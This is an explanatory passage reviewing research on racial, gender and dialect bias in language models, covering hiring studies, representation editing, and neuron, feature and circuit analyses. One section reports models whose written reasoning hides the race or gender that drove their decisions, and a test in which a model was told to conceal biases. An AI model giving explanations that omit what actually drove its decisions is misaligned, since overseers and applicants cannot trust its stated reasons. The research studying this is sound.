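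Naming a group in the prompt does not reliably trigger a model's safeguards against bias. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used a word association test on seven models to study Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that developed among people of several ethnic backgrounds. On a bias scale with a maximum of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while Qwen3-30B showed almost no bias. When the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic groups, the larger models' scores rose close to 1. The test may partly measure knowledge, since a model that links Straattaal words with certain names might only be predicting who uses them.

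Kondapally and colleagues got mixed results when they labeled each tweet with its dialect. When models rated tweets separately, the label reduced bias in Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3. When models saw both versions of a tweet side by side, the label increased bias in DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The researchers present this as contradicting Hofmann's finding that models are more positive when race is explicit, but Hofmann's prompts named a racial group and showed no text, whereas theirs named a dialect and still asked the model to judge a text in it.

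The basic finding about dialect therefore also holds for these newer models, although Kondapally and colleagues did not repeat the tests on jobs and verdicts. The largest differences they found were in ratings of articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication. The models rated the tweets, not their writers, so some of the difference may reflect a preference for standard grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found such a preference in all six models tested, which assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation even after a text in African American English. When the models had to choose between two continuations, though, Gemma 3 chose the one in the matching dialect 63.4 percent of the time.

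Training can also change a model's tone without removing the stereotype. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), models that wrote in the dialect produced stereotyped content about African Americans' upbringing, but with a more positive tone than human-written texts.

If the prejudice survived because alignment training never covered dialect, training on dialect examples should reduce it. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the same ratings it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, this reduced the average difference between the ratings of the two versions for about half of the traits. When it compared the two versions side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

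## Language models that screen job applicants

Training Llama on dialect examples changed its weights, but developers can also edit a model's representations while it runs and leave the weights unchanged. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this with models that decide which job applicants to interview, and nearly closed the average gaps between groups.

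Karvonen and Marks used up to 120 real résumés from people in information technology and varied only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. A model then answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get an interview. They tested four models whose internals are public (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3) and commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another forbade both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups.

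### Gaps that appear with company details

With a plain prompt, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points on average, consistent with earlier studies that found prompt instructions effective against bias. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the location of the jobs and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, Mistral's interview rate was 11.6 points higher for Black candidates than for White candidates with the same résumés. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was between 6 and 9 points. The models also tended to favour women, generally by a smaller margin.

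The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted passages from Meta's description that praised varied perspectives and might have encouraged the models to favour some groups. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Even an instruction that described the problem exactly did not prevent it. Told not to favour disadvantaged groups, Gemini still interviewed 53 percent of Black candidates and 42 percent of White candidates. Karvonen and Marks conclude that the parts of a prompt interact in ways that nobody can reliably predict. The acceptance rates suggest a partial explanation, as these averages for Gemini show:

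| Prompt | Candidates accepted | Lead of Black candidates, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, yes or no | 80% | 0.5 |
| Meta details, yes or no | 49% | 8.4 |
| Meta details, with written reasoning | 87% | 0.2 |
| Meta details, with reasoning, top 10% only | 47% | 7.2 |

A slight preference changes the answer only for candidates near the cut-off, and a model that accepts almost everyone has few of those. The instructions may therefore never have removed the preference, even in the plain test. But acceptance rates cannot explain everything, because GPT-4o's gap was 1.1 points with the plain prompt and 3.8 points with Meta's details and written reasoning, although it accepted 75 percent of candidates with the former and 80 percent with the latter.

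Other researchers have found instructions against bias unreliable. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, told the small model Gemma 2B not to discriminate in hiring, and its bias score more than doubled. Other wordings of the instruction made it reject every applicant. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instructions to ignore race and gender only partly reduced bias in the two models tested, and both still favoured Black people.

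### Shifting race and gender to a neutral value

Karvonen and Marks adapted a method called affine concept editing. They first found a direction for race and another for gender, using a separate dataset of short, invented decision scenarios. At each layer of the model, they calculated the average representation for one group, *r*₊, and for the other, *r*₋. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each coordinate by how much it normally varies, and scaled the result to a length of 1 to get the direction *u*.

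They then calculated a neutral value, *b*, halfway between the two groups along this direction:

*b* = (*r*₊·*u* + *r*₋·*u*) / 2

When the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every representation *v* to the neutral values for race and gender:

*v*′ = *v* − Σ (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

The sum has one term for race and one for gender. The edit applies at every layer and to every word or piece of a word in the prompt.

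Here is an invented example with two dimensions and only one attribute, race. Suppose the average representations are (10, 5) for White candidates and (7, 1) for Black candidates, and both coordinates vary equally. The difference is (3, 4), so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 10 and 5 along this direction, which makes *b* 7.5. One résumé with two different names then changes as follows:

| | White-associated name | Black-associated name |
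|---|---|---|
| Original | (8, 6.5) | (5, 2.5) |
| Moved to the neutral value | (6.5, 4.5) | (6.5, 4.5) |
| Moved to zero | (2, −1.5) | (2, −1.5) |

Both edits make the two versions identical, but moving them to zero puts them far from any representation the model normally produces. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose introduced affine concept editing in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) because typical representations are often far from zero, so zero does not mean that a property is absent. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the race and gender directions to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which switching off more of the neurons that respond differently to different groups could reverse the direction of the overall bias.

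In a real model, two versions of a résumé also differ in other ways, so the edit does not make them identical. Unlike LEACE, it does not guarantee that a linear probe will fail. But it greatly reduced the average gaps. The table shows Black candidates' lead in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions, and the change in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

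| Model | Plain prompt | Meta details | Meta details, edited | Change in MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and never above 2.5. These figures are averages, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. The edited Gemma-3 12B had an average gender gap of only 0.7 points, although it favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 with another.

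The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. With Meta's details, the model had selected 48 percent of White candidates and 59 percent of Black candidates for interviews. After the edit, it selected 67 percent of both groups. This is above both original rates, so the edit must have affected something besides the difference between the groups. The higher acceptance rate might have helped hide a remaining preference in Gemma, but not in Mistral, which accepted fewer candidates after the edit and still lost almost all of its racial gap.

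### Race inferred from a college

Employers sometimes remove names from applications to prevent discrimination. To test whether this is enough, Karvonen and Marks used résumés without names and added membership in a college's alumni network. They chose colleges of broadly similar academic standing in the same two cities: Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White.

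Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points, and the other two models by 2 to 3 points. The edit reduced the gap to about 1 point or less in three models, but Gemma-3 12B then favoured the mostly White colleges by 2.1 points.

A college can suggest things other than race, such as prestige or an academic focus. But the researchers had calculated the race direction from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, so removing it should have made little difference if the models had responded only to prestige. The result therefore suggests that the models represent race along the same direction whether a name or a college suggests it.

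### A category for the group but no stereotype found

Learning to predict words involves no labels for the race of job applicants, yet these models had a usable internal direction that represented it. Changing the models' activations along that direction changed their decisions, which shows that they used this information. This is good evidence against part of Johnson's claim, that such systems are unlikely to have categories that match social groups.

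Whether the models store a stereotype rule remains unknown. Karvonen and Marks never located anything in a model that linked Black candidates with being better employees. They did not need to find such a link, because holding race constant removes a decision's dependence on race wherever the link is stored.

It is also doubtful that the models were applying a stereotype. They favoured Black and female candidates for technical jobs, while the familiar stereotypes would disadvantage both groups. Johnson requires the output of a social bias to be a trait stereotypical of the group, and deserving an interview is not obviously such a trait. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether researchers can remove sensitivity to a group than of whether they can remove a stereotype.

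The researchers also had to suspect in advance that race and gender mattered, then find examples of each group and supply labels that the models had never received. They tested only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and did not examine age or disability. The résumés all came from one field, and the prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions. Colleges were the only indirect clue to race, so a hobby or a style of writing might still influence a decision along some other direction.

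Nguyen and Tan had less success with a similar approach. They had Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B make decisions about invented applicants for jobs and university places. Gemma admitted 62 percent of applicants with White names and 50 percent of those with Black names. The researchers trained a program to find 500 directions in the model's activations along which swapping two applicants' values had the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. Replacing every applicant's values along these directions with the average reduced Gemma's bias score by 57 percent for admissions and 38 percent for hiring.

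The directions from the admissions task also worked for hiring, but they failed when the researchers presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, and Gemma rejected almost everyone. These results may differ from Karvonen and Marks's because of model size or method. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last position in the prompt, while Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and position. A smaller study, *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), also had mixed results with Gemma-2 2B, as some edits reduced racial bias slightly and others increased it.

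Sun and colleagues, by contrast, reduced bias in Llama 3 by making race more prominent in its representations. Their model had to interpret the ambiguous words "black" and "white", whereas Karvonen and Marks's models judged people whose race they could infer. Hiding race may help when a model judges people but do harm when it has to interpret such ambiguous words.

A model can also represent race without treating applicants differently. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a White name and the other a Black name. The model approved about 27 percent of each group. The average difference between its internal representations of the two versions grew from layer to layer, then almost disappeared at the last one. Adding a large multiple of this difference to the middle layers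 turned nearly all approvals for applicants with White names into rejections. Shifting the representations the other way had little effect on decisions for applicants with Black names, although Qwen2.5 showed the opposite asymmetry.

This shows that the racial difference can affect decisions, but the researchers multiplied it by up to 40, far beyond what the model encounters in use. They also tried differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. Those differences were originally smaller, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of race from the effect of a larger change. Sparse autoencoders, which split representations into simpler features, revealed no feature for race.

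### Reasons that leave out the group

A model can make biased decisions without revealing the bias in its explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the settings where the models' decisions were biased. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been through extra training in reasoning, recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronoun reversed the decision, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. One of these résumés described about 20 years of military and government IT work. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model called the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the candidate was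 named Todd Baker, it judged someone with this background unlikely to be in the top tier and rejected him. Each explanation seems reasonable by itself, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison. A language model first reads a small sample of applications and suggests features that might affect decisions. For each feature, it then writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without. The program counts how often the decision changes in each direction and tests whether the imbalance could be due to chance. Another model then checks the explanations in the cases where the decision changed, and the program reports a bias if no more than 30 percent of them cite the feature as a reason.

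Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. For hiring, they reused Karvonen and Marks's résumés and found unstated preferences for women in five models and for Black-associated names in five. The effects were 3 to 5 points, smaller than in the original study. Their program also found preferences they had not specified in advance. QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

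To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to have certain biases and to conceal them. The program detected 85 percent of these biases. It can miss a bias if the first model does not suggest the relevant feature, and rewriting an application may change more than intended. Its results also depend on what counts as stating a bias. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' likely race, sometimes describing it as irrelevant. The program could count such mentions as openly stated reasoning, so a short list of hidden biases does not mean that Grok's decisions were fair.

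A model's reasoning may still contain less direct signs of bias. *BiasTrace* (2026) links biased answers to patterns that look neutral, especially overthinking. But asking a model to explain its answer does not reliably reduce bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle cultural clues. Asking for an explanation slightly increased the average disparity, though the effect differed between models.

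### How the bias varies with the model and the question

Later studies mostly agree with Karvonen and Marks about which groups models favour, but not about how consistently. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications with different names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Models from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names by up to 3 points, and most favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap for race or gender, but it might with a more realistic prompt, because the study's prompts named the employer and the job without describing the company's culture or limiting the number of interviews. *AgentFairBench* (2026) also found the lowest scores for names associated with White men, but describes this as its result most likely to be overturned by a replication.

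Alignment training may be one source of these preferences. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after alignment. The advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large afterward. Before alignment, the models had also barely responded to qualifications, whose effect then grew three- to fivefold. Much of the increase in the advantages may therefore reflect models learning to use the information in an application at all.

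Overall, the aligned models in the study chose disabled candidates 6 percent less often than other candidates with the same qualifications, and alignment had increased this penalty. In the one model family with fully public training data, examples about safety mentioned disability less often than race or gender. Karvonen and Marks's edit would not necessarily affect this penalty, because they did not estimate a direction for disability.

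A model can favour women in one decision and men in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 3 percent on average. Part of the gap came from added descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. But when the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter.

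*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models rated women as more qualified and hirable but recommended paying them less. The lower pay fits a familiar stereotype better than the interview decisions do. Karvonen and Marks measured only interview rates, so a developer would have to test their edit on salary recommendations before using it for them.

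## Searching language models for the neurons, features and circuits of bias

Editing along a direction for race nearly closed the average gaps in hiring decisions, but it did not show where in the models a candidate's race affects the decision. Other researchers have searched for such links in neurons, features (directions that a second program picks out of a model's activity) and circuits (sets of connections that together produce a behaviour). Some removed part of a bias with few visible side effects, but others badly damaged the model when they tried.

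Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each word or piece of a word has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through all the layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. As Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey, each of these components reads the residual stream and adds its output to it.

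Researchers usually study the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron has one list of weights that determines how strongly it responds to the current residual stream and another that determines what it adds to it. A neuron that responded to "nurse" and made "she" more likely would come close to a stored stereotype. Researchers can test a neuron's role by ablation, for example by setting its activity to zero.

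### Why one neuron can respond to several concepts

A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles, so some of them overlap. This is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours in two dimensions. One solution is to space the colours 120 degrees apart:

| Colour | First neuron | Second neuron |
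|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a colour, the network can multiply the two activities by that colour's numbers, add the results and treat a negative total as zero. A red object scores 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue, so only red registers. An object that is both red and green produces activities of 0.5 and 0.87. Red and green then score 0.5 each and blue scores −1, so the network still detects the right colours, but more weakly. If all three colours are present, the activities cancel out and no colour registers.

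Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks, but says it is unclear how much of the result generalises to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that such toy networks also suppress small interference, but that doing so weakens the signal.

Suppose a researcher switches off the first neuron to remove red. Red disappears, but the scores of green and blue objects for their own colours also fall from 1 to 0.75. Deleting the direction for red would do the same damage, because in this example that direction coincides with the first neuron.

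### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the overlapping concepts. Researchers train it on the activity of a finished language model. It rewrites each list of numbers *x* as

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*

where each *v* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is. The constant *b* is the same for every input, and *ε* is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both this error and the total activity of the features, so only a few features are active for any given input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used autoencoders with 64 times as many features as the model had dimensions. The errors still accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the model's activity.

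If an autoencoder found the three colour directions, it would represent a green object with an activity of 1 for green and 0 for red and blue. Removing red would mean subtracting red's activity times red's direction. That product is zero for a green object, so green would be unaffected.

The method depends on the autoencoder learning useful directions, and no one specifies in advance which concepts those directions should represent. Marks and colleagues interpreted each feature by reading the texts that activated it most and checking which words became more or less likely when they switched it off.

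### Scoring the connections in a circuit

The parts of a circuit are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge is a connection that carries one part's output to a later part. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, searched for the edges behind "us versus them" bias, a tendency to continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". This bias favours whichever group the prompt calls "we", so it differs from a stereotype about a particular group.

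They wrote 660 prompts about 165 identities, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". A list of words that had been rated for happiness supplied the positive and negative words. The bias score is

*L* = average over all prompts of (*P*₊ − *P*₋)

where *P*₊ is the total probability of positive words among the model's most likely next words, and *P*₋ is the same for negative words.

To measure the importance of an edge *E*, one can run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with "abc" in place of "liberals". One then repeats the normal run but sends the corrupted activity through that edge:

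Attr(*E*) = |*L*(normal prompt with *E* corrupted) − *L*(normal prompt)|

Llama-3 8B has 542,257 edges in this analysis, so testing each one separately would take far too long. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which *L* would change if the activity of the receiving component changed slightly:

score = |gradient of *L* at the receiver · (sender's normal output − sender's corrupted output)|

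This is a first-order approximation, so it assumes *L* keeps changing at the same rate. Suppose the bias score is 0.1 when an edge carries 0, rises steadily to 0.3 when it carries 1, and stays there for higher values. The edge carries 2 for the normal prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Replacing the 2 with 0 would lower the bias score by 0.2, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the approximation gives the edge a score of zero.

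Marks and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. In the example, the average gradient over the interval is 0.1, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives the correct effect of 0.2. Prama and colleagues used the simpler estimate and acknowledge that it may miss such effects.

### High scores, small circuits and selective removal

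Prama and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. High-scoring edges were mostly in the middle and late layers. As the researchers replaced the activity of the top-ranked edges, the attribution score fell sharply over the first 1 to 5 percent of edges and then levelled off. In GPT-2 Small and Llama-3, replacing the top 5 percent cut the score by at least 90 percent.

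They conclude that a small fraction of edges accounts for most of the bias. But this test measured the same score they had used to rank the edges, and its steep fall does not show that the model's behaviour changed as much. They also ran two tests of behaviour. In one, they kept only the 30 highest-ranked edges and measured how far the bias score moved from that of the full model. In the other, they replaced the activity of the top 1 percent of edges, or of an equal number of randomly chosen active edges:

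| Model | Ingroup score left with 30 edges | Fall in bias, top 1% replaced | Fall in bias, random edges replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 39% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14% | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 19% | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 36% | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The first column of percentages assumes that the small circuits scored lower than the full models, because the paper reports only the size of the difference. Recovering a third of the score is notable for thirty edges, which are a tiny part of a model, but the circuits still missed most of the score.

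High attribution, recovery by a small circuit and selective removal are different results, and none guarantees the others. An edge has high attribution if a linear estimate predicts that changing its activity would change the bias score, which could be true of an edge that carries the meaning of the whole sentence. A circuit recovers the bias if the bias remains when researchers disable everything else. If a model has two routes that can each produce the bias, one is enough to recover it, but cutting only that route leaves the bias in place. Removal is selective only if the bias disappears and the model's other abilities remain.

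Prama and colleagues' attempt to remove bias from Llama-3 also damaged its general language ability. Replacing the top 1 percent of edges lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, by 54 percent and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 101,000. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 words and pieces of words, so its predictions after the intervention were close to random guesses.

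Prama and colleagues take the damage as evidence that the bias is entangled with general language processing. But replacing random edges lowered the HellaSwag score by 50 percent and raised perplexity by about 303,000. The damage may show only that replacing the activity of more than 5,000 edges breaks a model, whichever edges are chosen. Replacing the top edges reduced the bias score more than replacing random ones, so the top edges probably matter more for that score. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from the general breakdown.

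It is also uncertain whether these are circuits for "us versus them" bias. In all four models, the next-word score was higher for "they" prompts than for "we" prompts (0.267 and 0.233 in Llama-3), the opposite of the expected bias. The expected difference did appear when the models wrote continuations of 30 words or word pieces. The main analysis also corrupted the prompts by removing the identity, not by changing "we" to "they". The edges may therefore show how a named identity affects the emotional tone of the next word, whichever pronoun follows the identity.

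### Circuits that change with fine-tuning

Prama and colleagues compared the 300 highest-ranked edges for "we" prompts with those for "they" prompts. The two lists shared 76 percent of their edges in GPT-2 Small, 69 percent in GPT-2 Large, 51 percent in Llama-2 and 33 percent in Llama-3. Two random lists would share less than 1 percent. The larger models seem to process the two kinds of prompts more separately, but Prama and colleagues warn against treating this as a general effect of size. Llama-2 and Llama-3 are nearly the same size but differ in training data and in other ways.

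The lists also changed after further training. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the complete works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts. GPT-2 Small kept 92 percent of its top "we" edges, Llama-3 about half, and Llama-2 only 2 percent. Fine-tuning intended to reduce the bias left 98 percent of these edges in GPT-2 Small but none in Llama-3. A change in the edges therefore doesn't show that the bias has gone, and a developer who had mapped a bias would have to search again after each round of training. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) also found that fine-tuning changed the circuits for gender and demographic bias in GPT-2 and Llama-2.

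Circuits with different edges can belong to the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models on a task that required copying a word from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for common and rare words had different edges, but each also worked for the other kind of word. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared edges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches under the same conditions also produced different edges.

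Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a circuit found under one condition works under another. Prama and colleagues compared lists of edges, so the low overlap could mean that the mechanisms differ or that the search picked different edges from the same mechanism.

### Features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues had more success with features. They used biographies and a small language model, Pythia-70M, to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do well by relying on gender. The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

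They searched for the features that contributed most to the classifier's answers and found 67. A person inspected each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, such as features that made words associated with women more likely. The researchers switched these off, and in one version then trained the classifier again on the original biased data:

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answers that match gender | Correct in the worst group |
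|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Answers unrelated to gender would match it 50 percent of the time. Removing features worked much better than removing neurons, even though the researchers had used the balanced data to choose the neurons. They could not have chosen neurons by inspection, because almost none had a recognisable meaning.

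*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that this task was too easy. Switching off only the ten features closest to the input, which mostly reflect individual words, gave 85.6 percent accuracy. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies gave 93.7 percent without using any features. In earlier work with 28 professions, removing such words left much of the bias in place, so a method that succeeds on this task may not work when the signs of gender are less obvious.

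The bias was also unusual because the researchers had created it by choosing male professors and female nurses. The experiment shows that a person can remove a shortcut from a classifier without gender labels, but not that they could remove a stereotype the language model had acquired from ordinary text.

### Recognising a name without stereotyping the job

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, by Zhengyang Shan and Aaron Mueller, comes closer to testing this. They studied Gemma-2 9B as well as the smaller Gemma-2 2B, which gave mixed results. They asked the 9B model to pair names with genders and races, and then to pair 41 professions with the same groups. Pairing professions with groups relies on a stereotype, but recognizing the group associated with a name can be useful, for example in translation. Sun and colleagues' finding that weakened representations of race can increase bias is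 another reason to preserve this ability.

Shan and Mueller switched off the 100 features in each layer that most affected the model's answers about names. For gender, bias in the profession task fell by 6.1 percent and recognition of names improved slightly. For race, bias fell by 34.2 percent and recognition by about 2 percent. Surprisingly, recognition survived even though the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on it. The model may have other ways to recognise names.

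The reduction in gender bias was small. Shan and Mueller measured bias by the KL divergence, which for gender compares the model's answers with an even split:

KL = *p*(men) × log[*p*(men) / 0.5] + *p*(women) × log[*p*(women) / 0.5]

If the model assigned a profession to men 80 percent of the time, the KL divergence would be 0.193. Reducing it by 6.1 percent would lower that share only to about 79 percent. In practice, most professions did not change. The reduction for race was larger but also uneven, since bias fell for engineers and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters.

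In a third task, the model paired professions with levels of education, and the researchers compared its answers with US labour statistics. Switching off the features that most affected its answers increased bias by 75.5 percent. The model began to answer "bachelor's degree" for almost every profession, including counsellors, to whom it had mostly assigned master's degrees before. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse" because the model seems to fall back on a common answer once it loses the information specific to each profession.

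A different set of features, chosen because their activity correlated with particular education levels, reduced this bias by about 31 percent. But features chosen by correlation worked poorly for race, and one combination of the two methods increased racial bias by more than 95 percent. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method that reduces one bias will reduce another.

### Silencing bias neurons

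Neurons can still be useful targets despite superposition. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, silenced neurons in three models and tested the models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They compared two ways of finding the neurons. The first selects neurons that are active for one kind of stereotyped sentence but not for other kinds or for Wikipedia text. The second gives the model a sentence such as "[blank] are always too sensitive about things" and uses a version of integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the probabilities of "women" and "men".

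Intervening on the neurons found by the first method reduced bias by 1 to 20 percent, compared with 22 to 85 percent for the second. Apparently, the neurons that respond to stereotyped text are not always the ones that lead to stereotyped answers. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2 Small, where switching off neurons that were much more active for stereotyped text barely affected how likely the model was to produce it.

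Silencing the neurons from the second method also reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions:

| Model | Bias score | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.47 → 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.60 → 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.39 → 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

The bias score comes from questions that do not give enough information to choose between two people. The correct answer is therefore "unknown", and the score is

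*s* = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1]

A model that picked one of the two people at random would give a stereotyped answer half the time and score zero. Some of Llama's improvement could therefore come from less coherent answers, although its general accuracy was still well above the 25 percent it would get by guessing among four options.

Gamboa and colleagues also compared the 500 neurons most important for each language and each kind of bias. Pairs of languages shared 7 to 31 percent of these neurons, and English and Chinese shared the most. Pairs of biases shared 11 to 81 percent. Silencing the neurons for gender bias could therefore affect other biases too, but might have less effect in another language.

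Reducing gender stereotypes in a model can also damage its factual knowledge of gender, which general knowledge questions can miss. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, distinguish stereotyped gender, as when a model assumes that a nurse is a woman, from factual gender, as when it knows that a sister is female. They silenced the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B that contributed most to stereotyped answers. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7 to 47.0 percent, but the probability of the correct answer to factual questions also fell, from 91.5 to 79.9 percent, which a test of stereotypes alone would have missed.

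One neuron in Olmo-7B contributed to predicting pronouns after "nurse" and after names and words such as "sister". The model may use the same parts to produce "she" in all these cases, with only the steps leading to those parts differing. Veloso and Schütze found a similar overlap in circuits. A circuit they extracted for stereotyped gender fully reproduced Llama's performance on one of the factual tasks.

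### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from whether a study used neurons or features. In the biography task, features worked better than neurons with the same model, the same data and the same number of each. But *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that switching off features from one set of autoencoders clearly reduced bias, while switching off those from two multilingual sets had almost no effect. No feature worked consistently across social categories.

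The studies also removed very different amounts and looked for different kinds of damage:

| Study | What the researchers changed | How they tested for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Prama and colleagues | 1 to 10 percent of all connections | Grammar, sensible endings, predicting ordinary text |
| Marks and colleagues | 55 features | Telling professors from nurses |
| *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* | 100 features in each layer | Recognising gender and race from names |
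| Gamboa and colleagues | Neurons with the largest estimated effect on bias | General knowledge in four languages |
| Veloso and Schütze | 10 or 50 neurons | Words with a factual gender |

Marks and colleagues needed the language model only to support one classifier, so their results would not have shown damage to its ability to write. Shan and Mueller changed the model's activity only at the end of the name or profession, just before the answer, which probably did less harm than replacing thousands of connections. Shan and Mueller might have found more damage if they had measured how well their edited model predicted ordinary text, and Prama and colleagues might have found less if they had changed only a few dozen connections.

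The biases differ too. Prama's score depends on the balance of positive and negative words, which matters in almost any text, whereas the biography classifier relied heavily on words such as "she". A bias that depends on a few recognisable words is probably easier to remove.

None of these studies compared the effects of removing connections, neurons and features from the same language model, using the same tests of bias and general ability, so they cannot show which of these differences matters most. The models were small, with at most 9 billion weights, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Biases may be organised differently in the largest current models, and outside researchers usually cannot examine the inner workings of the commercial ones.

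## Biases that arise where the groups do not differ

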